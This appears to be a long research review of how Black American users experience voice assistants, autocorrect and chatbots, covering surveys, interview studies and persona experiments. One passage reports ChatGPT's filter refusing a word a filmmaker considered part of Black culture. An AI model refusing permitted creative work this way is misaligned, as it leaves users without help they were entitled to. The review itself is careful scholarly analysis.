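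The University of Washington Sociolinguistics Lab's slides cover the early Atlanta sample of its survey, which had 97 respondents. Some described trouble with "men" and "mint", "writer" and "rider", and an AAE term that an Amazon Echo did not recognise. One person wrote that devices could never understand the names of anyone in the family. Another reported no problems and explained, "I use 'kings English' when using voice recognition systems".

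That last answer shows why the number of errors people report can understate the effort they make to be understood. Someone who switches to mainstream English before speaking to a voice assistant may report few errors because the switch prevented them.

The slides give percentages for five problems that respondents could tick about voice technology: 23% for "force me to change the way I talk", 21% for having to repeat themselves, 20% for having to finish the task by hand, 20% for the technology ignoring their background, and 16% for it taking their words out of context. These are probably shares of all the ticks, not of the people, because respondents could tick several problems and the figures still add up to exactly 100%.

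The later paper by Liang and Wassink supports this reading. Of its 86 Atlanta respondents, 44% said the technology ignored their background and 37% said it took their words out of context. Both figures are a little over twice those in the slides, which is what we would expect if each person ticked slightly more than two of the five statements. If so, about half of respondents said that voice technology forces them to change the way they talk, not 23%.

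Liang and Wassink also asked what people do when the technology does not understand them.

| Response | Atlanta (86 people) | All four sites (215 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 87% | 83% |
| Change speech or code-switch | 58% | Asked differently elsewhere |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 50% |
| Imitate the assistant's speech | 16% | 27% |
| Ask someone else to do it | 10% | 22% |

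Liang and Wassink interpret the third row as people giving up speech recognition completely. This seems unlikely for most of them, since all the respondents said they regularly used voice technology. Some may have abandoned one device, and others may have meant only that they put the phone down and typed. In the Atlanta slides, three people listed switching to typing as a strategy, and one repeated "representative" to an automated phone line until they reached a human.

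Atlanta respondents were less likely than those at any other site to report each of the four problems in the paper, including being ignored as a group. For example, 17% said they felt self-conscious about their speech, compared with 44% in Tucson, where most respondents were Native American. The Atlanta team recruited partly at a conference of Black engineers, who may be unusually comfortable with technology, so these results do not show that Black Americans have fewer problems than other groups.

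Some people felt much worse than annoyed. One Atlanta respondent wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Another felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" but was still willing to provide voice recordings for pay to improve the technology. In Atlanta, 62% said they would provide recordings and 31% said they might.

### Code-switching and clear speech

Both the diary study and the survey found that many people change how they speak to voice technology, but neither shows exactly what they change. An AAE speaker might code-switch, saying "She usually works late on Mondays" instead of "She be working late on Mondays". They might also keep the AAE sentence and say it slowly and loudly, which is not code-switching.

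"Technology-directed speech" is researchers' term for the slow, loud speech that people of many backgrounds use with machines. Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language* gives two main explanations, neither of which involves dialect. People may treat a humanlike device as a person who is having trouble hearing, or they may have learned a separate routine for talking to devices.

Speaking more carefully and shifting toward mainstream English overlap. A speaker of African American English who usually says "accep" for "accept" might pronounce the final "t" when talking to a phone, which is both more careful and closer to mainstream English.

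A Gulf Coast respondent told Liang and Wassink about putting on a "white voice" for Siri when the request was urgent. Another person there described speaking slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner. Both changes may have worked, but only the first speaker described it in terms of race. Speaking slowly takes time and can feel silly, but code-switching means setting aside a way of talking that people may associate with family and community.

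Most of the available percentages don't separate changes of dialect from other changes in speech. Mengesha and colleagues asked whether participants had ever modified "the way you talk", then reported the answers as people modifying their dialect. They acknowledge elsewhere that researchers still need to find out whether such changes involve dialect at all. In earlier work that they cite, people lengthened their vowels after Siri misheard them, which is not a change of regional dialect. In Atlanta, Liang and Wassink combined changing one's speech and code-switching in a single answer option. At the other three sites, 73% of people spoke louder, 71% slowed down, 67% enunciated more and 60% changed words or phrases. Changing words is not necessarily code-switching either, since a person might only be making a vague request more specific.

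### Black older adults and a Google Home

In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching* (Harrington, Garg and colleagues, 2022), participants themselves made the comparison with code-switching. The researchers recruited 30 Black adults aged 50 and over from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit between March 2020 and January 2021. Twenty-five were women, and 17 had never used a stand-alone voice assistant. Participants wrote down health questions in a paper diary for five days, discussed them in interviews, and then asked a Google Home speaker questions. The researchers could compare what participants said about the device with its record of each request.

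The conversations broke down in three ways. All but two participants had trouble waking the device, which responded to "Hey Google" or "Okay Google" but not to "Hi Google" or "Google" alone. One participant, P39, left out the greeting in 13 of 14 requests. The device also cut people off. When someone said they were a borderline diabetic and asked for information on prevention, it answered after the word "information" and gave general facts about glucose intolerance. Sometimes the device said it could not help. It failed on "how do I find if I'm diabetic" but gave a useful answer to "what do I do if I'm diabetic".

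Participants repeated themselves, spoke louder, over-articulated or reworded the question. Some gave up and asked about something else. Many blamed their own technical skills.

Many participants said they were misheard because the device expected standard English. One warned that users must speak very clearly, with "No ebonic" and no names outside "the Caucasian round". Some mentioned avoiding "gonna", "wanna" or "fixin", or speaking with less inflection. Another said that people might change their words, "kind of like a code-switching", and that "we do it all the time", depending on the listener. Several felt that planning what to say defeated the purpose of a device meant to give quick answers. One said they would have to write their questions down first.

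Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of these breakdowns better than age or inexperience. Their evidence is mixed. Participants' accounts do show that they connected the device with a lifetime of adjusting their speech for others. But any beginner could forget a wake phrase or pause too long, and the failed questions the researchers quote are close to mainstream English. "Gonna" and "wanna" are also common in casual speech of all kinds. The study did not include white beginners of the same age or test the same questions in different accents, so it cannot show how many breakdowns were due to dialect. It is better evidence of what participants expected from the device and why they expected it.

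The researchers say the comparison with code-switching might not have emerged if the people collecting the data had not shared participants' cultural background. Participants could mention code-switching without having to explain it. The shared background may have brought out something other interviewers would have missed, encouraged participants to see ordinary difficulties in racial terms, or both.

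Older Black adults want more from voice assistants than to have their words understood. In *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults*, Brewer and Harrington (2023) held design workshops and interviews with 16 people about voice technology that would better understand cultural context. They found tensions between making the technology fair, inclusive and representative. For instance, an assistant could transcribe every group equally well and still fail to understand what a user's church or neighbourhood means to them. Brewer and Harrington also note that it is unclear whether a language model can represent Black culture more fully.

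### Whether errors cause the change

People often say they change their speech because voice assistants make errors. *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (Cohn and Mengesha, 2024) tested part of this explanation by measuring speech directly. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), the researchers recorded 19 Black adults who had experienced problems with voice technology. Each person asked the same questions as if talking to a voice assistant, to someone they knew well and to a stranger, which produced 153 recordings.

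Participants spoke more slowly to the imagined assistant than to the imagined people, and varied their pitch less. The slower speech fits the general pattern of how people speak to technology. The flatter pitch is harder to classify, because the linguist Nicole Holliday found that AAE speakers' intonation also depends on whom they are talking to, and some of the older adults in Chicago and Detroit counted speaking with less inflection as part of code-switching. Since participants asked the same questions each time, the experiment could show little about changes in grammar or vocabulary. It also included no speakers of other varieties, so it cannot show whether AAE speakers adjust more than other people do.

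How often participants reported errors did not explain how much they changed their speech. This is a problem for the simplest version of the claim, that each person learns only from the errors they experience, because people who experienced more errors should then have slowed down more.

However, the result does not rule that version out. Everyone in the sample had experienced problems, so the comparison did not include people who never meet errors. As a rough guide, with only 19 people, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Errors may lead people to adjust their speech, but people who adjust successfully, like the Atlanta user of "kings English", then meet fewer errors. These two effects could cancel out in a comparison of errors and speech, even if errors had caused the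 adjustment.

In the experiment, participants slowed down even though the imagined assistant never misheard them. Errors can still add to the change. Speech Technology describes research in which people lengthened their words and raised their pitch further when correcting a misunderstanding.

People may instead start with an expectation they learned elsewhere. Before they had used the Google Home, some of Harrington and colleagues' participants assumed that they would need something closer to standard English. They could have learned this from other people's stories about voice assistants, from years of speaking differently at work, or both. Michelle Cohn similarly says that people have a set "mode" for talking to technology, which she links to the higher error rates for some groups. The recordings support the idea of a mode, but they do not show where it came from.

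Errors are therefore probably one reason people change their speech, but people seem to adjust even without experiencing many errors themselves. If they adjust because they expect to be misheard, a more accurate assistant will not end the habit immediately, since people who never try their ordinary speech will not find out that it now works.

### Newer voice systems

Most of this evidence concerns older technology. The Google Home sessions ended in January 2021, Mengesha and colleagues published their diary study that November, and Wenzel and colleagues imitated the assistants of the early 2020s. None of these devices could hold the open conversations that people now have with chatbots' voice modes.

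Liang and Wassink collected answers until August 2025, so some of their respondents may have used newer systems. But the experiences they quote mostly involve Siri and Alexa, and they do not report results separately for chatbots. More recent research addresses related questions. *Black older adults' perception of using voice assistants* (2025) used concept videos to explore how an assistant might support medical recovery, and *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) concerns interactive ways to evaluate voice bias in conversations with AI. There is still no study like the 2021 diaries in which Black users record what happens when they talk to a current chatbot day after day.

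Some of the older complaints are probably out of date. A modern language model should understand "how do I find if I'm diabetic", and people no longer need to repeat a wake phrase during a voice conversation. Trouble with accents and names may remain, because the software must still recognize these from the sound.

Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) quotes Williams, a Howard University researcher, as saying that people "shouldn't have to code-switch" with their personal devices. The article's error rates date from 2020, so they don't show how well current systems perform. To help improve these systems, Williams and her team used funding from Google to recruit more than 530 African Americans in 32 states for a project on Black speech. Even companies with many Black customers may need to recruit speakers this way. If those customers switch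 to mainstream English when they talk to their devices, recordings of their requests will contain little of the speech the software most needs to be trained on.

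## How Black users judge what chatbots write

A chatbot does not have to understand an accent when the user types, so complaints about written AI are mostly about what the software assumes, leaves out or changes. Four complaints are easy to confuse. Suppose a Black woman types "My manager be switching my hours" and asks a chatbot to help her write to the manager.

- Stereotyping means assuming things about the user because of race. The chatbot might take it for granted that she works in fast food.
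- Erasure means treating a white or mainstream default as neutral. If she also asks how to wear her hair to the meeting, every suggestion might suit only straight hair.
- Correction means marking the user's own language as wrong. The chatbot might tell her that "be switching" is a grammatical mistake.
- Loss of voice means making the user's writing sound like someone else's. She might ask the chatbot to shorten her draft and get back a letter that opens "I wish to express my concern".

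Stereotyping means giving the user's race too much weight, while erasure means ignoring it where it matters. Correction and loss of voice often occur together, but either can happen alone. For example, a tool can underline a word in red as an error without changing it, or rewrite a whole passage without marking any word as an error.

### The study of Google Docs and ChatGPT

Much of the evidence for these complaints comes from interviews by Basoah and colleagues, who also watched participants use writing tools. Of the 172 people who answered the screening survey, 71 qualified and 13 completed both parts. These seven women and six men all had a degree or were working towards one. At least seven studied or worked in computing, so they probably knew more than most users about how such tools work.

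Each session consisted of an interview of about 30 minutes and 15 to 20 minutes of observation, in which participants wrote gossip in Google Docs and then read ChatGPT's continuation of it. Participants were judging a very early ChatGPT, since one of them mentioned that it was 2023 and the researchers submitted their paper in January 2024.

Basoah and colleagues write that they avoided direct questions about the technology's benefits and risks, but their interview guide included questions about whether chatbots had features that were "exclusionary to Black people" and whether chatbots helped or hindered the Black community. The guide balanced questions about harm with questions about help, but the questions would still have led participants to think of autocorrect as a racial matter, even if they had never done so before.

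The team's codebook had 23 codes, including separate ones for positive, negative and mixed emotions, and for text that did or did not match the participant's own style. The paper reports themes and quotations, but describes how many people held each view only as "many" or "some".

Before showing participants the continuation, the interviewer asked how they thought ChatGPT would handle the story. According to Basoah and colleagues, participants expected the tools to adapt to the way they wrote, yet often did not expect to see themselves reflected in the technology. Participants seem to have thought that a good tool should handle their language, but doubted that existing tools would. One man, asked whether developers had Black people in mind, answered "Probably not", because software marked his middle name as a mistake.

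### Autocorrect and red lines

Some of the participants' strongest feelings were about having their language corrected. A systems administrator said autocorrect changed her slang until her messages made no sense. A portfolio manager (P8) expected that if she typed "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect), she would be asked "Did you mean flake?" Participants also said software underlined names common among Black people but rarely underlined names that seemed white. One student said corrections sometimes made her feel "kind of dumb", though she knew her English was good and only "a bit different".

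People minded most when the software interrupted private conversation. P2, a graduate student, resented having to "uncode switch" in messages to friends, where she had expected to be free of other people's standards. P13, another graduate student, suggested separate settings for creative and academic writing, but then withdrew the idea because calling standard English "academic" would still rank other kinds of English below it.

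Almost all these complaints concern spellcheckers and autocorrect, which are older and simpler than chatbots. A basic spellchecker flags words missing from its dictionary, so it will flag a rare Polish surname too. Researchers would have to compare equally common names to find out whether it flags Black names more often, which this study did not do. A dictionary that left out more Black names than other equally common names would be a form of bias even if nobody intended it.

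The live test with Google Docs went better than some of the experiences participants remembered. P2, who said she hated the red line, was surprised that the software did not flag "baby mama", and said that its suggestions did not affect her voice. P13 said of spellcheck, "I use it all the time", and praised it for formal papers, although she found it frustrating elsewhere. Both women seem to have judged the tools separately for each kind of writing.

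### ChatGPT's version of the gossip

None of the people Basoah and colleagues quote thought ChatGPT had matched their style exactly, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. One woman gave it "A for effort". P2 called the result "cute" but repetitive, and said she would have told the story differently. P1 could see that ChatGPT was trying to match her tone, but she thought the result read like a script, and it had turned her story about spilled coffee into a lecture on responsibility.

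P13 was impressed that ChatGPT could continue the story at all, but found the result "almost disrespectful". The slang reminded her of 1970s films, and she felt the software was making "a lot of assumptions" about her.

The one exchange that the paper prints in full gives some support to that charge. The interviewer asked ChatGPT to keep the participant's tone and vernacular, but it used more dialect than she had. Her message about celebrity rumours used texting slang, such as "sus" and "sum like that", but never "ain't". ChatGPT's continuation used "ain't" three times and added "one of them thriller movies" and "stay woke".

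ChatGPT may have treated "girl" and "lil" as signs that the writer was Black and added features it associated with Black speech. Or it may exaggerate any casual style. Giving it similar messages from white users would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the participant got a caricature of her message, which is a loss of voice even if a racial stereotype didn't cause it.

A stereotype can also be flattering. The life stories that Dunlap and McCoy generated with the models were full of hardship but extremely positive in tone. Dunlap and McCoy warn that this positivity can make portrayals of AAE speakers melodramatic, which also makes them less faithful to authentic usage. Users may find flattery harder to object to. For example, someone who asks for help with a cover letter may hesitate to complain if the chatbot keeps praising their resilience.

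Writing software can make a message sound unlike the user through its tone as well as its dialect. In an experiment for *Beyond Fairness Metrics*, Kadoma (2026) had people write with suggestions from GPT-4 in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. Those who got hesitant suggestions were more likely to say that the final message sounded like them and to feel in control of it. So a Black writer who finds that a chatbot's draft "isn't me" may be reacting to its confident tone instead of, or as well as, its whiteness.

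### What the default leaves out

P6, a graduate student who used ChatGPT to plan short films, asked it for dialogue between himself and someone else. The dialogue began "Hey, dude, how are you doing?" He corrected ChatGPT several times without getting the "ethnic feel" he wanted. Though the greeting wasn't offensive, he objected because the chatbot's version of an ordinary conversation was unlike the ones he had, and he wondered who had programmed it that way.

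A safety filter can have a similar effect. ChatGPT refused to include a word in P6's script that it treated as offensive but he considered part of Black culture, so he wrote that part himself. He had mixed feelings and was "kind of happy" that it had refused. Smith and colleagues use "cultural erasure" for a related problem, in which AI censors parts of Black history while correcting for bias.

P13 sometimes used ChatGPT to design lesson plans but refused to use it for lessons on Black history. She expected it to give the highlights of an event and leave out the consequences for Black people, as she thought books did.

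Writing coaches at Howard University, a historically Black university, ran a small test for such omissions. In *HBCU Writing Centers Confronting the "Canonized Corpus"*, Anderson, Bramwell and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Claude ten times for the best works of American literature. The answers named only 13 books. The coaches stress that ten were by white authors and ten by men, and argue that chatbots inherit the biases of the established canon.

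This is stronger evidence that the list is narrow than that it erases Black writers. Three of the 13 books are by Black authors (Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* and two novels by Toni Morrison), a higher proportion than Black Americans' share of the population. None is by a Latino, Asian American or Native American author, and the newest dates from 1987. The result also depends on the word "best", which encourages a chatbot to repeat conventional opinion. To test P13's worry about what a history lesson would leave out, historians would need to check the content of the lessons.

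### One participant's reading of a red line

P2's interview shows how past discrimination can affect someone's reading of an ambiguous output. She said when people were snarky to her, she always had to ask herself whether it was because she was Black, or a Black woman. She found being "always on guard" mentally exhausting. She also worried that employers' software might reject applicants who lacked a "white sounding name" or belonged to a Black honour society.

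P2 already had this history when Word underlined her name. Word doesn't explain the red line, so, as with a snarky remark, she can't tell whether bias is the cause, a problem known as attributional ambiguity. Another user might add the name to the dictionary and forget about it. P2 felt that the tool treated "anything that's not White" as a mistake, and said it made her self-conscious about using the underlined words.

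Someone who has often met racial bias can reasonably suspect it in the next unclear case. But the suspicion comes from the earlier cases, so it cannot show whether this one involves bias. We can learn a lot from P2's reaction about what a red line can mean to a user, but little about how Microsoft chose the names in its dictionary.

P2 did not herself connect snarky people with red lines. The interviewer asked about Black American life before asking how she judged the tools, which may have led her to associate the two more closely.

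### Why participants thought the tools were biased

Many participants blamed the people who made the tools. One woman, P4, thought these developers were mainly white or Asian men. A man, P12, had received racist political rhetoric soon after his workplace introduced a chatbot, and concluded that a team of racist white people must have developed the chatbot.

Others thought about the market. One man said "we weren't the target audience". The systems administrator suspected that companies had deliberately left Black people out because they assumed Black people would not use the tools much. P4 thought companies first made a product work, then looked for ways to make money, and considered people of colour only to "prevent uproar". A friend at Apple had told P6 that the company scanned Black employees' faces to add to its facial recognition data. P6 took this as a sign that the data had not included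 enough Black faces to begin with.

A few explanations were about what the software learns from. P13 thought technology would overlook Black people because history books had. P2 said that if the people training a system are biased, their bias will end up in it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the cause is who builds the tools, hiring Black developers should help, and P13 said she would feel more comfortable with a tool from someone in her community. But if the cause is the training text, a Black team using the same text could get much the same answers. A model can learn racist rhetoric from the internet even if no engineer is racist, so P12's inference about the developers' beliefs is weak. He had better reason to blame the company for releasing the chatbot without catching the problem.

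Interviewees could see only what the tools produced, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Smith and colleagues compared the 91 research papers in their review with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports about generative AI and Black communities. The public sources traced harm to history and institutions, while the research papers usually traced it no further than the dataset. Most of the interviewees' explanations were closer to those in the public sources, although many interviewees had technical training. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, because people choose the dataset and the texts in it have a history.

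### Speed and help with formal writing

The same participants used these tools constantly and often liked them. P5, a graduate student in computer science, used ChatGPT to fix grammar, answer emails quickly and draft recommendation letters. Others used it for code, travel plans and storyboards. P6 told ChatGPT whether he was writing to a friend or a professional, and set the length and tone. This gave him more control than autocorrect did. P2 thought autocorrect had made her lazy about spelling, a drawback unrelated to race.

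Of the benefits participants described, they connected help with formal writing most closely with being Black. A business analyst thought the tools would help Black people communicate confidently with people all over the world. P1 thought a text generator could help someone write an email that would pass an employer's automated screening and get them a "foot through the door". She had also seen her parents, whose first language was not English, use the suggestions to deal with business vendors.

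An audit supports P1's reasoning about screening. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate the same sentences in AAE and standard English. All 19 rated the AAE versions as less professional, and on average they also rated them as less likely to come from an educated speaker. An applicant whose email goes to such a model would probably do better writing in standard English.

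P8 said people use Grammarly, a writing assistant, to sound more intelligent, and come out sounding "like a Caucasian person". She did not equate American with white herself, but thought that some people did. A user who asks for formal English and gets it has no complaint about the tool. They may still resent having to ask, but that complaint is about employers and teachers who think less of other ways of writing.

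Readers may suspect that polished writing came from a machine. Defender Network quotes a writer who heard that Grammarly had flagged their work as AI-generated, although they had not used AI. This complaint is about how readers and detection software judge a person, so it is separate from the four complaints about chatbots.

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether readers suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Participants judged press releases by invented freelancers, such as "Darius Washington" and "Brett Larsen", whose names and photographs suggested their race. Suspicion of AI use lowered the writing's ratings and the freelancer's chance of being hired, with no evidence that it did more harm to one group than to another. The researchers found some signs of unequal suspicion by gender and nationality, but do not list race among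 the differences. The race experiment used only men's names associated with high social status, and the press releases were in standard English, so it did not test how readers would treat a Black writer whose style suddenly changed.

### Students' views

Surveys of students give a more favourable picture than the interviews. In Ellucian's *The Shift Ahead* (2025), 98% of the students surveyed at historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) used AI. However, the survey included only 55 students, according to The EDU Ledger's *HBCUs Lead in AI Adoption Despite Infrastructure Gaps, New Report Finds*, and Ellucian sells software to universities. Faculty in the survey were concerned about algorithmic bias, according to Huston-Tillotson University's *Survey Finds Near-Universal AI Adoption at HBCUs*. Buyinza (2026), in *Black Teens Lead In AI Use For Schoolwork, Pew Survey Shows*, reports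 that about six in ten Black teenagers use AI for help with schoolwork.

Students may use chatbots heavily without liking what they write. *Writing with AI at the Margins* examined this more directly in a survey of 102 students and 25 faculty at a minority-serving institution. Of the students, 64% used AI to revise their work and 43% to make it clearer, but only 21% to complete assignments. Students and faculty both considered help with grammar the best use of AI. Multilingual students valued help with standard academic English, much as P1's parents did. Yet students worried that AI could weaken their voices and make writing from different cultures sound alike.

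The survey and interview findings are similar on loss of voice but differ on correction, which Basoah and colleagues' participants often resented. The task may explain much of this difference, since students revising an essay have usually accepted that the teacher wants standard English, while people texting a friend haven't asked to be corrected. The populations also differ. A minority-serving institution can have many students who are not Black, and someone learning English may welcome a correction that would annoy a native speaker of AAE.

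Anderson and colleagues suggest another reason Black students might welcome a chatbot. Some assignments treat white experience as central or ask students to write about their own racial traumas, and a chatbot can take over some of the tiresome or painful work of finding ideas. The coaches encourage students to experiment with chatbots, but they fear that students who pass their writing through one will give up their own voice. They recommend asking a chatbot narrow questions about ideas the student already has instead of requesting an essay.

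## Whether an assistant should sound Black or be built for Black users

People who hear these complaints often conclude that assistants should be more "culturally aware", which can mean several things. For example, a tenant might type "My landlord be cutting the heat off" and ask what to do.

- An assistant that understands AAE takes this to mean that the landlord keeps doing it, which matters to anyone advising a tenant.
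- An assistant that replies in AAE answers in the tenant's own variety instead of standard English.
- An assistant with a Black persona or voice might introduce itself as a Black woman named Ebony, or read its answer aloud in a voice that sounds Black.
- An assistant that draws on Black sources might suggest a Black tenants' group, or explain the city's history of housing discrimination.

All four are forms of cultural tailoring, which means designing a system's content, sources, persona or language for a particular community. An assistant can have any of these features without the others. Understanding AAE is much less controversial than the other three, and most Atlanta survey respondents were willing to provide recordings that would help.

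### Replies in AAE

Basoah and colleagues tested chatbot replies in AAE in their experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty*. The 498 participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. They said they often used AAE, understood it well, and were at least somewhat likely to say things like "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak".

The videos showed a card trick and people passing basketballs, and each came with ten questions about details that are easy to miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One version of the chatbot began its answer with "Of course, I think it's..." and the other with "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". Participants never saw the rest, so they had to decide whether to accept the answer from this wording alone.

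The main analysis covers the 399 people who said one chatbot definitely sounded like AAE and the other did not at all. About 70% preferred the one that used standard English. They accepted 72% of its suggestions, compared with 68% from the AAE version, a difference of about one suggestion in 28. They also trusted the standard version more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. These differences were about 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Neither version gave them a clearly stronger sense of social connection.

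People who trusted a chatbot more also accepted more of its suggestions, but the link was weak. Trust accounted for about 7% of the variation in reliance on the AAE version and 11% on the standard one.

Participants gave some of their reasons in comments. The researchers tagged 78 comments as praising the standard version for clarity, 58 for formality and 27 for reliability. Fewer criticised the AAE version as unnatural (17), a joke (13), improper English (8) or disrespectful (7). Basoah and colleagues conclude that people preferred standard English mainly because the chatbot could not use AAE naturally or respectfully, but clarity and formality came up much more often in the comments. However, the clarity tag included comments that the chatbot seemed educated or confident, so it mixes ease of understanding with prestige.

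One person disliked the idea of AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black", and another wrote that the AAE version "sounds like a prank". But 44 comments described a personal connection with it, and one participant said its answers "felt more like me talking".

The chatbot's AAE may have been part of the problem. GPT-4 translated the phrases from standard English, and the researchers kept those that at least four of five judges associated with AAE. The judges could be of any race, and they chose which variety a phrase resembled but didn't rate how natural it was. One phrase that passed, "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be", oddly uses habitual "be" for the colour of a watch in a single video. The translation also changed "I'm fairly certain" to "kinda certain", which sounds less sure and could make people less willing to accept a suggestion in any dialect.

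The setting may have mattered too. The questions were in standard English and participants typed nothing to the chatbot, so the chatbot used AAE with people who had not used it first. The experiment is good evidence against adding AAE phrases to a factual tool for every Black user, but weaker evidence about a casual conversation in which the user sets the tone.

### Chatbots of the user's own race

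Liao and He, in *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, reported results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They built a mental health chatbot with personas of different races, conveyed through strong visual cues. They randomly assigned 212 people to a chatbot of their own race, a chatbot of another race or a control group. Sharing the chatbot's race affected how close people felt to it, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they were disclosing things and how much they wanted to continue.

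*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* summarises the direction of these effects: people felt closer to a chatbot of their own race and were more satisfied with it, and Black participants preferred a match most strongly. But if the three groups were about equal in size, only about 70 people across all races talked to a matching chatbot, so the comparison between races is based on small samples.

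Dialect can also signal a character's race without a picture. *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (2024) describes research by Iacobelli and Cassell in which African American participants recognised a virtual character's ethnicity from its language and preferred characters of their own ethnicity.

Other studies give less support to racial matching. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), people played a cooperative game with AI partners presented as Black or white, or with a control partner. In a survey afterwards, all racial groups favoured the partners presented as white. Black players had positive opinions of the AI in every condition, though they scored notably lower with the control partner.

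*Why That Robot?* (2026) examined how people explained the robot colours they chose for different occupations. It found that robots close to a person's own skin tone did not appeal to everyone. Black participants gave performance or capability as the reason in about 20% of their answers, compared with 5% for Asian participants.

### A Black voice without a stereotype

A voice can sound Black without using slang. Apple added two Black voices to Siri in 2021, and *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* describes an IBM team's effort to make one for businesses. The team wanted the voice to use standard grammar and vocabulary with the pronunciation and intonation of African American English.

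In September 2022 the team held three focus groups with 17 Black employees, who discussed their hopes and fears for the project and chose an actress from audition recordings. The employees wanted a voice that represented them, but they worried about stereotypes and did not want it to speak "Ebonics". One asked the team to "give us representation, but don't give us too much representation". Others doubted that a single voice could represent so many regional accents and ways of speaking.

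The team then played ten short clips of the finished voice to online workers across the United States, who had to choose the speaker's race. Of 713 answers, 62% were "White" and 27% "Black or African American". For a comparison voice built from a white woman's recordings, 85% of answers were "White" and 2% "Black or African American". Results for the Black voice varied widely between clips, with 84% of listeners hearing a Black speaker in one and 11% in another.

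Black employees who heard the voice in a later focus group were certain that it sounded African American. They suspected that other listeners took a professional voice for a white one because they expected a Black speaker to make grammatical "errors" or use a limited vocabulary. The software's training may also have weakened the actress's accent. To make the speech smoother, the developers had trained it on 5.5 hours of her speech and 60 hours of speech from four people who were not African American. The employees' certainty is evidence against this explanation, but they had also compared the voice with the actress's own recordings, which the online workers had not heard.

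If the employees are right, a company cannot easily satisfy both its Black customers and a general audience, because a voice that most Americans recognise as Black might need the exaggeration that the focus groups feared. The company could decide that recognition by Black listeners is enough, but IBM's tests did not show whether those listeners would choose the voice for their own devices.

### Sesi and Dr. Ebony

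Researchers at the University of Washington worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer, on a chatbot to encourage mammograms. Much of the feedback was about the chatbot's claimed identity.

In *Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming*, Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues (2024) showed a rough design to Black women in interviews. Of the 20 they asked, 18 thought it would be useful for scheduling. The team then developed a more detailed version called "Sesi", which means "sister" in Sotho, a southern African language, and showed it to three focus groups with nine participants in total.

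Participants were frustrated that the name equated African and Black American experience. "We've never been to Africa," one said. Another felt that the chatbot "didn't speak to me as being a Black woman" and asked who had made it. Participants questioned whether the persona knew what she was talking about, and some worried about privacy.

Participants did like seeing women who looked like them, including a Black mammography technician, and asked for more information about breast cancer in Black women. Most thought they would be comfortable using the chatbot, and they said they would use it if it were quicker than a phone call. They objected to how poorly the chatbot was tailored to them, and some wanted more tailoring.

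A focus group participant suggested another name, Ebony, which the team used in its next study. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 to one of five versions of the chatbot. Four had a picture of a Black woman, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and either direct or polite. The fifth had no name, picture or personality. Participants watched an animation of the opening messages, then rated from 1 to 5 their trust in the chatbot and how likely they were to use it to schedule a mammogram.

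| Version | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The polite doctor persona scored highest on both trust and intention to use, but the evidence that it works better than the others is weak. Overall, the five versions did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.29) or intention to use (p = 0.07). In direct comparisons, the polite doctor scored significantly higher than the version without a persona (p = 0.04 for each measure), but with this many possible comparisons, one or two such results can easily arise by chance.

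It is also unclear how much politeness mattered. Participants rated the polite and direct versions as about equally polite and equally direct. Their written comments suggest a slight difference, since 13% of those who saw a polite version called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 7% for the direct versions and 2% for the version without a persona.

The experiment cannot show whether the persona's race made a difference. Every persona was a Black woman, so any advantage over the plain version could have come from her race or from having a face and a name. Including a white or Asian doctor with the same script would have helped separate these effects.

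In their comments, many women were glad to see a Black persona, and one wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." A woman who saw the plain version suggested adding a Black avatar. But 16 women across the four persona groups found the name Ebony stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive. One thought the doctor would have been just as effective as "Dr. Melissa". Another said of the picture that not all women of color have natural hair and big hooped earrings. These critics were a small minority of the women who commented. A community organisation's founder had chosen the picture and a Black woman had proposed the name, so involving Black people in design evidently does not guarantee that other Black people will like the result.

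Several women also disliked the survivor because she said that a mammogram had saved her life even though, as one participant pointed out, "She is just a chatbot."

### Liv and other companions with a race

In September 2023, Meta introduced AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who described celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and praised her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. When the profiles went viral in early 2025, critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut the profiles down. Meta had invented Liv's life and built her character from familiar cultural markers.

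*Stereotypically Yours* (Claire, Shi and colleagues, 2026) begins with Liv's story and examines what happens when people choose an AI companion's race themselves. AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The study consists of an audit of three language models and interviews with 12 people who use companions.

The audit used 300 personas, each with a given race, gender, income and age. The researchers told each model to answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness as these personas. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, Ministral-14B's answers as Black men scored about 21 points higher than its answers as otherwise identical white men. The gap was about 8 points for Qwen 3.5-9B, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference.

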